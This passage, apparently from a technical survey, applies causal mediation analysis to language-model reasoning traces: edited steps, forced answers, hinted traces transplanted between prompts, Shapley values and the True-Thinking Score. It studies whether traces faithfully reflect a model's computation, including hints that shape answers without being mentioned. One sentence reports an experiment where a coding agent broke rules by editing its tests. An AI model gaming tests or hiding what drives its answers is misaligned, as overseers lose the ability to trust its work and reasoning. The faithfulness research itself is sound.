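If the model continues from the edited step, inserting a mistake and paraphrasing a step both belong in the first row and differ only in the choice of s′. Replacing the trace with dots belongs in the sixth row, with the dots as r′.

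Several recent experiments estimate total effects. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changes one step, cuts the trace there and makes the model continue. The paper argues that this isolates the link from trace to answer better than asking for the answer in a separate turn, because continuing the trace prevents the model from re-deriving the answer from the question. This claim seems too strong, because the model can still recompute the answer in its continuation as long as the question is in the prefix. The total effect includes any correction that results from this recomputation.

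*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a similar design with inserted text. For 50 queries and three open models, the researchers placed a hint inside the model's reasoning, let the model continue, and sampled 100 responses per query. They compared how often the responses contained an expected element with and without the hint. Without the hint, the model generated its own text in that position, so the estimand contrasts one fixed string with the distribution of text the model could generate there. Deleting a step and regenerating involves the same kind of comparison, and some of the regenerated text may repeat the deleted step.

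Experiments that keep the suffix usually use one trace per question, and so one suffix. In the seating example, such an experiment would find a direct effect of 0.05 in nine traces out of ten (0.95 − 0.90) and 0.20 in the tenth (0.40 − 0.20). The 0.065 figure is the average over many traces. The model in this example writes m after s′ 30% of the time, so the pasted combination occurs naturally, but a real suffix of several hundred words may have almost no chance of following the altered step.

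The estimand also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. If we subtract probabilities, the direct effect is four times as large after m′ as after m, but if we subtract their logarithms, it is about thirteen times as large (0.69 against 0.054). On the log scale, more than half of the average effect would come from the one trace in ten that contains the wrong count.

### What a forced answer measures

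In truncation with a forced answer, the researcher cuts the later steps and puts the cue c in their place, so the model cannot write new steps to replace them. Early Answering, a test from 2023, compares q(s, c) with the answer after the full trace, so it measures what the rest of the trace adds when the model may write nothing else.

This can differ a lot from what the model was going to do. After the first step of the egg problem, the forced probability of 19 is low, but V is already close to one because the model would go on to subtract the broken eggs.

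V also obeys a rule that the forced probability does not. Its value before a step is the average of its values after each step the model might write:

V(before the step) = Σ P(t) · V(t)

On average, then, writing another step leaves V unchanged. A step raises V only if it is better than what the model would usually have written. The forced probability, by contrast, can rise with every routine step of a calculation, because each step produces a more useful number. A jump in that probability shows when the answer became available, but the model may have been almost certain to write that step anyway.

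*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of test to models that reason in six successive vectors rather than in words. One test set a single vector to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and recorded how often the answer changed. The other stopped the model after each vector and decoded an answer. On commonsense questions, most of the problems the models could solve were solvable after the first few vectors, and zeroing a vector changed fewer than about 10% of answers in most settings. On arithmetic, the share of solvable problems often kept growing up to the sixth vector, and zeroing a vector changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models. The effect of zeroing sometimes peaked in the middle of the series, which the early answers alone would not have revealed. The share of solvable problems can never fall at later vectors,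 because a problem counts as solved from the first stop at which the model gets it right, even if the model would get it wrong at a later stop.

One way to look for important steps is to cut the trace just before the probability of the answer jumps. But *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that the shortened text may still be enough for the model to re-derive the answer, and describes its own method as measuring timing rather than the causal importance of steps.

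### Natural, controlled and interventional effects

In statistics, a *mediator* is a variable that a treatment affects and that may in turn affect the outcome. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. Aspirin is the mediator, and there are several ways to hold it constant while varying the drug.

The *controlled direct effect* is the drug's effect when every patient takes the same chosen dose of aspirin. The *natural direct effect* is its effect when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. For that patient, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a substantial dose of aspirin is not.

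In the seating example, the two controlled direct effects are 0.05 with the later text fixed at m and 0.20 with it fixed at m′. The natural direct effect of replacing s with s′ has a magnitude of 0.065, because it weights the controlled effects by how often each text follows s. If we started from runs that contain s′ and kept their suffixes instead, the later text would be wrong 70% of the time:

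Σ P(m | s′) · q(s, m) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565

The direct effect for the same two steps and model would then be 0.565 − 0.41 = 0.155, more than twice as large. So a study that keeps suffixes has to specify which version of the step they came from.

The *indirect effect*, which runs through later text, is ambiguous in the same way. If we keep s′ in place and switch the later text from the kind that follows s to the kind that follows s′, the chance of a correct answer falls by 0.83 − 0.41 = 0.42. If we keep s in place instead, the same switch lowers it by 0.895 − 0.565 = 0.33. The total effect of 0.485 is the sum of 0.42 and the direct effect of 0.065, or of 0.33 and the direct effect of 0.155. The two effects that start from the original run, 0.065 and 0.33, add up to only 0.395. The remaining 0.09 arises because a wrong count lowers the chance of a correct answer more after s′ than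 after s.

Published definitions differ on whether the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total effect. Pearl measures both natural effects from the same baseline, so their sum can differ from the total. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, defines the indirect effect at the other level of the treatment, which makes the two add up. Both conventions are valid, but the percentage of an effect that "goes through the reasoning" depends on which one a study uses.

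Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives what Miles calls the *portion eliminated*, which is not an indirect effect. In the seating example, it is 0.485 − 0.05 = 0.435, the amount of the effect that would disappear if somebody always supplied the right count. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012) explains why treating this difference as an indirect effect is misleading. The controlled effect can vary with the level at which we hold the mediator, even if the treatment does not affect the mediator.

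*Interventional* effects, a third option, involve assigning each individual a mediator value drawn at random from a distribution, such as that of aspirin use among similar patients on the drug. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* calls this a stochastic intervention, as opposed to a deterministic one, which sets a single value. The stochastic version is much easier to justify statistically because it doesn't require knowing what a particular patient would have taken.

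Miles objects that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero when no individual has an indirect effect. To see how this could happen with reasoning traces, let m now mean that the later text includes a check of the result, and suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Questions | Chance of a check after s | Chance of a check after s′ | Correct with a check | Correct without a check |
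|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Hard | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The step determines whether the model checks its work on easy questions, where checking doesn't affect accuracy. Checking makes a large difference to accuracy on hard questions, but there the step doesn't affect whether the model checks. The step therefore doesn't change any answer through checking. If we pool the questions, a check follows s 75% of the time and s′ 25% of the time. Assigning checks to the hard questions at these pooled rates gives accuracies of 70% and 30% respectively, and averaging over all questions gives an indirect effect of 20 points. Drawing replacement text from the traces of other questions, or sorting sentences into broad types and pooling them, could produce this error. Drawing the later text from the model's own distribution after the exact prefix avoids it.

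### Copying text between contexts

Natural effects are controversial in medicine because they require a combination that nobody can observe. To find the natural direct effect of the drug, we would have to treat a patient and give them the amount of aspirin they would have taken if untreated. Pearl, following the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, notes that this would mean testing the same people twice, with and without treatment. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) quotes a stronger statement by Robins and Thomas Richardson that, without further assumptions, the natural direct effect does not match any comparison possible in a randomized experiment on the treatment, the mediator and the outcome.

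The usual way around this is to assume *cross-world independence*. Roughly, how much aspirin a patient would take without the drug must not help predict how that patient would respond to the drug at a given dose of aspirin, once we account for measured characteristics. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) shows that under this assumption we can combine two ordinary experiments, one measuring how the mediator behaves and one measuring how the outcome depends on it. But the assumption concerns two situations that can never both occur, and Miles points out that no data could refute it.

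With a language model, the experimenter can build the impossible patient. We let the model write its later text after s, copy that text, paste it after s′ and ask for the answer. If the program draws fresh random numbers for each token, cross-world independence holds by construction. The text M(s) that the model writes after s then carries no information about Y(s′, m), its answer after s′ and m, and the average outcome of the pasted run is

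E[Y(s′, M(s))] = Σ P(m | s) · q(s′, m)

This is the sum that gave 0.83 earlier. Natural and interventional effects are equal here as long as the prefix is complete, because a fresh draw from P(m | s) can replace the text from a particular run without changing the effect.

The argument only works if the mediator includes everything between the step and the answer. Miles explains that natural indirect effects can't be recovered from ordinary data when the treatment changes another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. If we treat one later sentence as the mediator, every sentence between it and the edited step may be such a variable. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, count three indirect routes when one mediator can affect another: through the first alone, through the second alone, and through both. By the same logic,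 a step followed by ten sentences has 1,023 indirect routes to the answer. Keeping the whole suffix blocks all of them, which isolates the direct effect but doesn't show which later sentences mattered.

Researchers can use regression to estimate the finer breakdown, but this requires assumptions that copying avoids. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black women or white men. They regressed the decision on the name and on which types of sentence appeared in the trace. The sentence types accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect across eight résumés, although the mediation was statistically significant for only five. That percentage is an indirect effect only if nothing else in the trace influences both the sentences and the decision.

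### Swapping the trace or the question

Mediation analysis can also take the question as the treatment and the whole trace as the mediator. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied this to twelve models. They had GPT-4 alter each question, for example from "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to the same question about Neptune, and discarded poor alterations by hand. With x₀ and r₀ for the original question and its trace, and x₁ and r₁ for the altered ones, they defined

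Indirect effect = accuracy(x₀, r₀) − accuracy(x₀, r₁)

Direct effect = accuracy(x₀, r₀) − accuracy(x₁, r₀)

A large indirect effect means the answer depends on the trace, and a large direct effect means it depends on the question. Both formulas start from the original run, so the two effects need not add up to the total effect.

Paul and colleagues call an effect *natural* if the tested model wrote the traces and *controlled* if GPT-4 wrote them. In the statistical literature, a controlled effect is one measured with the mediator held at a chosen value. Pearl argues that a controlled indirect effect in that sense cannot exist, because no choice of mediator value removes the direct effect. The "controlled indirect effect" that Paul and colleagues report is the effect of one trace compared with another while the question stays fixed.

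Their results for ChatGPT allow a comparison of the two kinds of trace, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Task | Author of the traces | Indirect effect (trace swapped) | Direct effect (question swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | GPT-4 | 2.6 | 13.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | ChatGPT | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | GPT-4 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
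| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal understanding | GPT-4 | 4.6 | 10.8 |

On StrategyQA, ChatGPT seems to rely more on the trace than on the question when it wrote the trace, and much more on the question when GPT-4 wrote it. On arithmetic, the indirect effect is almost the same whichever model wrote the trace. The traces may differ in quality as well as authorship, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of authorship, but it does show that the author of the trace has to be part of the estimand.

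The swap does not always hold the reasoning fixed, either. GPT-4's indirect effect on arithmetic was only 21.0 points, and Paul and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often treated the swapped steps as wrong and then wrote correct ones. Its score therefore mixes reliance on the given trace with the effect of new text that the formula leaves out.

An accuracy difference also cannot exceed the model's starting accuracy. The indirect effect for LLaMA-3-70B fell from 66.9 points on arithmetic problems with two reasoning steps to 37.5 on problems with six. Paul and colleagues interpret this as a loss of faithfulness in longer reasoning. If the model also solved fewer of the longer problems, the largest possible effect would have been smaller, and some of the decline would have followed from that alone.

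These measures are still in use. In the 2026 paper on CASE, Wang and colleagues report both as a check on models they trained to depend on their traces. They define a faithful process as one in which the question influences the answer only through the trace:

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

In their notation, z is the question and x is the trace. Under this definition, the question's direct effect on the answer should be zero, and they treat an answer that changes with the question as a sign of a shortcut. I'm not sure it always is. If a trace discusses Vulcan and the question asks about Neptune, a sensible reader would answer the question and disregard the trace. A model that does the same gets a worse score than one that follows the trace without detecting the mismatch.

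The meaning of "direct" is also unclear here. When the question changes but the text of the trace stays the same, the model still recomputes its internal activations for every token of the trace. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these activations carry information about the question, and they count that information as passing through the trace. An experimenter who swaps the question and keeps the text will count it as direct. Whether this computation counts as mediated therefore depends on whether the mediator is the text or the activations at its tokens.

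### Reasoning written under a hint

The cleanest use of copied text so far involves hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* considers questions to which the researchers added a suggestion, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a particular option. Let p be the probability of the suggested option, x and c the plain question and its trace, and xₕ and cₕ the hinted question and its trace. Then

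Natural direct effect = E[p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)]

Natural indirect effect = E[p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)]

To estimate the indirect effect, the researchers moved a trace written under the hint to a prompt without it. They used traces from three small models that did not mention the hint. With the professor's remark, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for every model and task. Its size relative to the direct effect varied. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two when the hint gave the answer in a block of metadata, and the indirect effect was when black squares marked the correct options in worked examples. In a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, traces written under the metadata hint made the suggested option less likely, so the indirect effect opposed the direct effect.

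Two features of this experiment weaken the conclusion. First, the language model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint had a recall of only 31%, so some of the supposedly silent traces may have mentioned it. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on traces without any hint words, and those findings held up. Second, as with the driving model, copying the conclusion stated in cₕ would produce a large indirect effect without any use of the reasoning.

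The transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues, in which they pasted the opening of a hinted trace under the question without the hint, addresses this by moving the trace in pieces. Their model was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B. On each of the 40 questions, all from the MMLU exam benchmark, the professor's remark had raised the rate of the suggested wrong option by at least 10 percentage points. With 100 continuations for every number of sentences i, they estimated

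T(i) = P(suggested option | x, first i sentences of cₕ)

T(0) is the rate at which the model picks the option with no hint. The difference T(i) − T(0) is the influence carried by the first i sentences when the model writes the rest without the hint. Because the new continuation can respond to the transplanted sentences, this difference is a total effect of those sentences. It is only part of the hint's indirect effect, since the hint no longer shapes what comes next.

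T(i) usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint's influence is subtle, spread out and cumulative. The unhinted model did not immediately reject the transplanted reasoning, which suggests that the sentences were plausible even without the hint. The word "Wait", which often introduces a change of direction, appeared 30% less often in traces written under a hint. Macar and colleagues call this pattern "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. On this view, the trace is a real but biased reasoning process and may contain no false sentence.

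The gradual shape is good evidence that no single decisive sentence carries the hint. The rise itself is weaker evidence of the hint's influence, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the suggested option. Any such trace must raise that option's probability to nearly one by the time it states its conclusion, with or without a hint. A fair comparison would use traces that reached the same wrong option without a hint. If their curves looked the same, the transplant would show how this model reaches wrong answers in general, and the hint's contribution would be to make such traces more common.

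### The policy for the rest of the run

Every total effect also depends on how the text continues after the edit. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, make this dependence explicit for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many actions. At certain points in a run, their experiment randomly decides whether to intervene, for instance by having a stronger model review an action before the agent takes it. They define the effect of intervening at one point, after history h, as

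b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h]

Here 1 means intervening at this point, 0 means not intervening, and π is the policy that decides all later interventions. If later reviews continue at random, b is the value of adding one more review to the others, and if none follow, it is the value of a single review on its own. These are different quantities even for the same action in the same run, because a later review might catch the error that an earlier one missed.

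We also cannot add up such effects to find the effect of a whole policy. In one experiment by Sawarni and colleagues, a coding agent sometimes received feedback that encouraged it to break the rules by editing its tests. This feedback raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 after the fifth. Sawarni and colleagues also consider a policy that gives this feedback only to agents that have already received it. The feedback may well affect those agents, but the policy has no effect because no agent ever receives the feedback for the first time.

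The same reasoning applies to edited traces, with π now standing for whatever produces the later text:

Effect of s compared with s′ under π = Σ π(m | s) · q(s, m) − Σ π(m | s′) · q(s′, m)

If π is the model at its normal sampling settings, the effect in the seating example is 0.485. If the program instead always takes the most likely continuation, and m and m′ diverge at a single token, then m always follows s, m′ always follows s′, and the effect is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If a supervisor replaces every wrong count with the right one, the effect is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Keeping a suffix and forcing an answer are extreme cases of the same formula, in which π produces one fixed text whatever the step was. Removing a step's content every time it reappears is another choice of π.

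Sampling temperature therefore changes the estimand as well as the amount of noise. If two researchers make identical edits to the same model, but one samples at temperature 0.8 and the other at zero, their total effects can differ as much as 0.485 and 0.75 do here, and more samples will not remove the difference.

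## What a zero effect means when steps are redundant

A step's total effect and direct effect can both be zero even though the model used the step, if something else would have led to the same answer. That could be another sentence with the same information, or a calculation that the model does only because the step is missing. A zero alone therefore doesn't establish that the model didn't use the step, though researchers often take it as evidence of that.

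### Causes that make no difference

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. Lewis did not equate this with causation, because some causes fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, does not fire. Without A, B would have killed him, so the death does not depend on A, even though A caused it. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*.

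In another case, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken the bottle, this is *overdetermination*. Lewis thought people have no clear intuition about what caused the effect in such cases.

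Lewis could use a chain of dependence to explain why assassin A caused the death. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has already held fire, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on A. This explanation fails for Suzy, because Billy's rock would break the bottle even if hers vanished in mid-air. Lewis later proposed looking at small alterations instead. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken differently, but the same change to Billy's rock would have made no difference.

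Similar cases occur in reasoning traces. If a researcher deletes "24 eggs" and the model redoes the multiplication, the new multiplication is like the second assassin, since it happens only because the step is gone. If the trace already contains 24 twice, the two copies are like the two rocks, since both are present before the deletion.

### A result stated twice

Suppose the trace for the egg problem reads, "4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. So Mia starts with 24 eggs. She drops 5 of them," and a researcher then forces the model to answer. Call the first two sentences A and B. Let v(S) be the probability that the model answers 19 when S is the subset of {A, B} left in the trace. In this invented example, v is 0.95 if either or both sentences remain and 0.35 if neither does.

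Deleting A changes nothing, and neither does deleting B. Deleting both lowers the probability by 0.60.

The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, divides this joint effect between the sentences. It averages the difference a sentence makes over every order in which we could add the sentences:

Shapley value of A = ½ · [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v(A, B) − v(B)] = ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0 = 0.30

B also gets 0.30, so the two shares add up to 0.60. Leo Gao's *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (2023) applied this method to reasoning traces because a model's output may depend on several places in the text combined, as in a vote. If three numbers agree, editing one of them barely changes the output, but each gets a Shapley value of one third.

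Gao replaced the numbers in a sample trace with underscores, in every combination, and recorded how this changed the probability of each later number. The attributions were more spread out in more capable models, with an average entropy of 0.80 nats for text-davinci-001, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. These are roughly equivalent to an even split among 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 earlier numbers. If this pattern holds generally, single edits miss more dependencies in more capable models, but one sample is weak evidence. Gao also warned that the underscores make the text unlike the models' usual input.

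Shapley values also hide how the sentences work together. In the table, v is always 0.95 with both sentences and 0.35 with neither.

| Relation between A and B | v with only one of them | Effect of deleting one | Effect of deleting both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.95 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Both are needed | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

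Single and joint deletions together distinguish these three cases, but the Shapley value is the same in all of them. None of the columns distinguishes overdetermination from pre-emption, because a model that uses only A when A is present, and B when A is missing, also produces the values in the first row.

Lewis's alterations suggest a way to separate them. We could change A to 28 while leaving B at 24, then do the reverse. If the answer follows A both times, the model was probably reading A. But each edit makes the trace contradict itself, which may lead the model to recalculate.

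A commenter on the post objected that Shapley values allow sentences to be added in any order, whereas order matters in a language model. The calculation still makes sense, because each sentence keeps its place in the text. But if we add sentences only in the order the model wrote them, A gets the full 0.60 and B gets nothing. This is a reasonable way to credit the sentence that introduced the information, but it is less suitable for finding which sentences the answer relies on, since B alone is enough.

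*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes the same case about the internal components of networks. Neurons with similar effects mask each other if researchers disable them one at a time. Mueller recommends intervening on sets of components, and also activating inactive components to see whether they are sufficient. Mueller writes that single ablations would find a pre-empting cause and miss only its back-up. In the rock example, however, watching only the bottle would reveal neither cause, because the bottle breaks even without Suzy's throw.

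Mueller also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. The components' contributions usually add up, so each one can still be measured. Overdetermination seems more likely in reasoning traces, where models often repeat a result word for word.

A trace of 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to test, but researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues instead estimate importance parameters in a structural causal model, so the number of runs they need grows only in proportion to the number of units in the trace. Because so few runs cannot determine every possible interaction, the credit that duplicates receive must depend partly on the form of that model.

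### The True-Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests each step by altering it in two contexts, first with the earlier text intact and then with that text corrupted. A step that merely repeats an earlier one should have an effect in the second test, because the original is now wrong.

They treat each sentence as a step. To score a step s, they keep the steps before it, C, cut everything after it, and append "The final result is". They then record p, the probability of the answer that the model gives when forced to answer after its full trace. To corrupt a step, they shift its numbers at random by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, or delete the step if it contains no numbers. To corrupt the context, they shift the numbers in all the earlier steps. With primes marking corrupted text, the True-Thinking Score (TTS) is:

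Necessity = p(C, s) − p(C, s′)

Sufficiency = p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)

TTS(s) = ½ · (|Necessity| + |Sufficiency|)

They use absolute values because a wrong step that misleads the model still affects its answer.

In the egg trace, sentence B has a necessity of zero because A also contains 24. If we corrupt A to 26, the chance of the answer 19 might be 0.85 when B still contains 24 and 0.25 when B contains 27. B then has a sufficiency of 0.60 and a TTS of 0.30, whereas deleting B alone would suggest that it has no effect.

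Zhao and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics. They call steps with minimal effect *decorative* and report the share of steps with a TTS of 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME, a harder competition, one 7-billion-parameter model had an average TTS of about 0.03, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. High- and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace, and most of the low-scoring steps were calculations.

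They then pruned traces by score. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave it the rest, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. They also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average trace shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of one third (the paper incorrectly reports 66%). On the easier GSM8K problems, its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

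### Does a low score make a step decorative?

The pruning results are good evidence that many low-scoring steps are dispensable. If these steps had low scores only because they duplicated each other, removing them together would have lowered accuracy. However, a low-scoring step may repeat a high-scoring one that survived the pruning, and the model may have used both in the original run. If a surviving sentence states the answer, the model could also copy it from there.

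For some self-checks, there is more direct evidence that the model could have used correct information in the text but did not. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the model wrote a correct, low-scoring check after an incorrect derivation and still gave the wrong answer. They computed the average difference between the network's activations on high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations on the check, which corrected up to about 51% of the answers.

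For other steps, a low score is much less informative. Early in a hard problem, the chance that a forced answer matches the final answer may be below 0.005 whether or not the step is intact. The step's TTS must then also be below 0.005, because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed the larger one. A plan that determines everything the model writes next could easily score this low, because forcing an answer prevents the model from carrying out the plan.

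An effect can also be near zero because the model's confidence is already near its ceiling. In one of their examples, the model derives the correct answer, cot x, before it writes a check. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, but no further step could have made it noticeably more confident. The altered check was also easy to recognize as wrong, because it had exponents such as −1 and 5 where the original had 2.

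The corrupted context causes a different problem. Suppose the question is what 3 adults at $10 and 4 children at $3 pay in total. The trace reads, "The adults pay 30. The children pay 12. So the children's share is 12," and the answer is 42. If we change the 12 in the last sentence to 13, the model can still get 12 from the sentence before, so the necessity is zero. Now suppose we corrupt the context so that the adults pay 32 and the children 11. A model that uses the last sentence answers 44 when that sentence has 12, and 45 when it has 13. It follows the step exactly, but the probability of 42 is close to zero both times. The sufficiency is therefore zero, and so is the TTS.

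This can happen to any backed-up step that the model must combine with other numbers from the trace, because the corrupted context makes those numbers wrong too. The context is also unlike anything the model would write, since nearly every number in it is slightly off. A model that detects the errors might answer from the question alone, which would give every step a sufficiency of zero.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score is approximate and may miss causal pathways. The score is better evidence that traces contain a lot of dispensable text than that any particular step is decorative.

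### Deleting one step and deleting many

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, ran single-step interventions on five open models. They used mathematics problems that the model solved with its trace but got wrong in at least four of five attempts without one. They also removed sentences that stated the answer or were sufficient alone. They then changed one step at a time in four ways:

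- They deleted the step.
- They replaced it with "Let me think..." and enough dots to match its length.
- They had another model paraphrase it.
- They replaced its internal activations with the average of the activations the same sentence produced in ten unrelated traces.

In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes had a meaningful effect on how often the model answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps even when the altered step is important.

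The choice of problems supports this explanation. On these problems, removing the whole trace usually ruins the answer, so at least some of the steps must matter. But many steps could instead each contribute a little. Each success rate was based on five sampled answers, so it could change only in increments of 20 percentage points, and an effect of one or two points would rarely have been visible.

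Removing steps in groups provides evidence against this alternative. Nikankin and colleagues found the shortest opening of each trace that was enough for the correct answer, then removed steps from it until removing any other step would push the success rate below 80% or make the text too improbable for the model. With their best method, the remaining core averaged 18% to 31% of the steps in that opening, depending on the model and dataset. They could not have removed so many steps if each made a small, equal contribution. If core steps also have no effect when deleted from the full trace, as their explanation implies, then other steps must be compensating for their loss.

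The question itself can also make a step redundant. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures the largest share of a correct trace that can be cut from the end while a forced answer stays correct. This share was above 60% for all four models on both benchmarks. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the median trace needed only its first step, which suggests that the models could nearly answer from the question alone. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the share was between 46% and 85%.

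Measured redundancy also depends on the unit of deletion and the difficulty of the problem. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports redundancy of 0.51 for sentences and 0.33 for paragraphs. Redundancy fell from 0.58 on easy problems to 0.34 on hard ones.

### Step scores as a training signal

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model's weights instead of the text, so that neither a kept suffix nor a regenerated one can make up for the edit. For each step, they train a copy of the model to be less likely to write that step after its prefix h, while keeping its other outputs close to the original. They take the answer a that the original model gives when forced to answer after h, and compare how probable it is under the two models:

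Credit = |ℓ(a | h) for the original model − ℓ(a | h) for the altered model|

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The step does not appear in h, and a is the answer the model would give before writing the step. The credit therefore measures whether suppressing the model's tendency to write the step also disturbs its answer at that point, not the effect of the written sentence. If a model can do a calculation only by writing it down, its answer beforehand may be a guess, and the step could get a low credit even though the final answer depends on it.

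Li and colleagues used these credits in reinforcement learning that rewards correct and short traces. They reinforced low-credit steps less and protected high-credit steps from the length penalty. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model's average response shrank from 6,557 to 2,491 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. An earlier method with the same kind of length penalty but no step scores reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens, so the credits probably account for much of the extra shortening.

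Replacing the weight changes with simple perturbations in a smaller model gave similar accuracy and somewhat longer responses. This kind of training can work without distinguishing unused steps from steps whose information is repeated elsewhere, because dropping either is harmless as long as one copy of the information survives. Shorter traces with the same accuracy are therefore not evidence that the omitted steps were unused.

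### Telling the explanations apart

A zero can mean that the step was idle, that other text backed it up, or that the model repaired the edit. Combining several edits can help to separate these explanations:

| Edit | If the step was idle | If other text backed it up | If the model repairs the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the step, force an answer | No change | No change | The answer changes |
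| Delete the step and all its copies, force an answer | No change | The answer changes | The answer changes |
| Delete the step, let the model continue | No change | No change | No change, but the missing content reappears |

The table holds only if the model has to write to repair anything. If it can redo 4 × 6 without writing it down, a repaired step looks idle in every row. Copies can also be hard to find. The later line "19 eggs are left after she drops 5" implies 24, but a search for repeated numbers would miss it. More than one explanation can apply to the same step.

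It helps to use problems that the model cannot solve without a trace. In a separate experiment, Gao changed one number in each of GPT-4's correct traces for grade-school problems, discarded the rest of the trace and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 68% of the time overall, and 65% of the time on problems that it got wrong when it had to answer immediately. It did not know the answers to those problems from the start, so it must have either used correct information elsewhere in the text or recalculated the altered number.

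## Text the model would not have written: overlap and how to measure it

A researcher can measure the effect of any string inserted into a trace, even one the model would never write. But conclusions about the runs a model makes on its own require edits that could have occurred in those runs. Statisticians call this condition *positivity* or *overlap*. It is easier to check for a language model than in most other settings because we can compute the probability of each edit directly.

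### Positivity in observational studies

In a study without random assignment, researchers compare treated and untreated people who share the characteristics x that influence treatment. Positivity requires both kinds of people to exist for every x in the population:

0 < P(T = 1 | x) < 1

The probability in the middle is the *propensity score*. If doctors give the eczema drug to every patient with severe disease, there are no untreated severe patients to compare them with, and a larger sample doesn't help.

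Near violations are also a problem, as Kennedy (2017) explains in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*. A common estimator weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they got, so if 2% of severe patients go untreated, each of them counts as 50. A few patients can then determine the result. The problem is worse with sequences of treatments. Kennedy calculates that a trial that randomizes a treatment at ten points in time needs nearly 12,000 patients for a 99% chance that every possible sequence occurs.

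Positivity is hard to satisfy with text because text has so many features. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden characteristic, with good overlap between the groups. When they replaced this characteristic with many noisy proxies, as an analyst does when adjusting for a whole document, the estimated propensity scores moved toward 0 and 1, and more of them became extreme as the number of proxies grew. Adjusting for more text can therefore reduce overlap even as it removes confounding.

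With reasoning traces, this trade-off is extreme. Holding the whole prefix fixed removes all confounding, but after a few sentences almost no two traces still share a prefix, so a fixed collection of traces contains almost no comparisons for any one step. A researcher who can run the model avoids this problem by starting many runs from the same prefix, and can read the propensity score from the model's probabilities instead of estimating it.

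### What an experimenter needs overlap for

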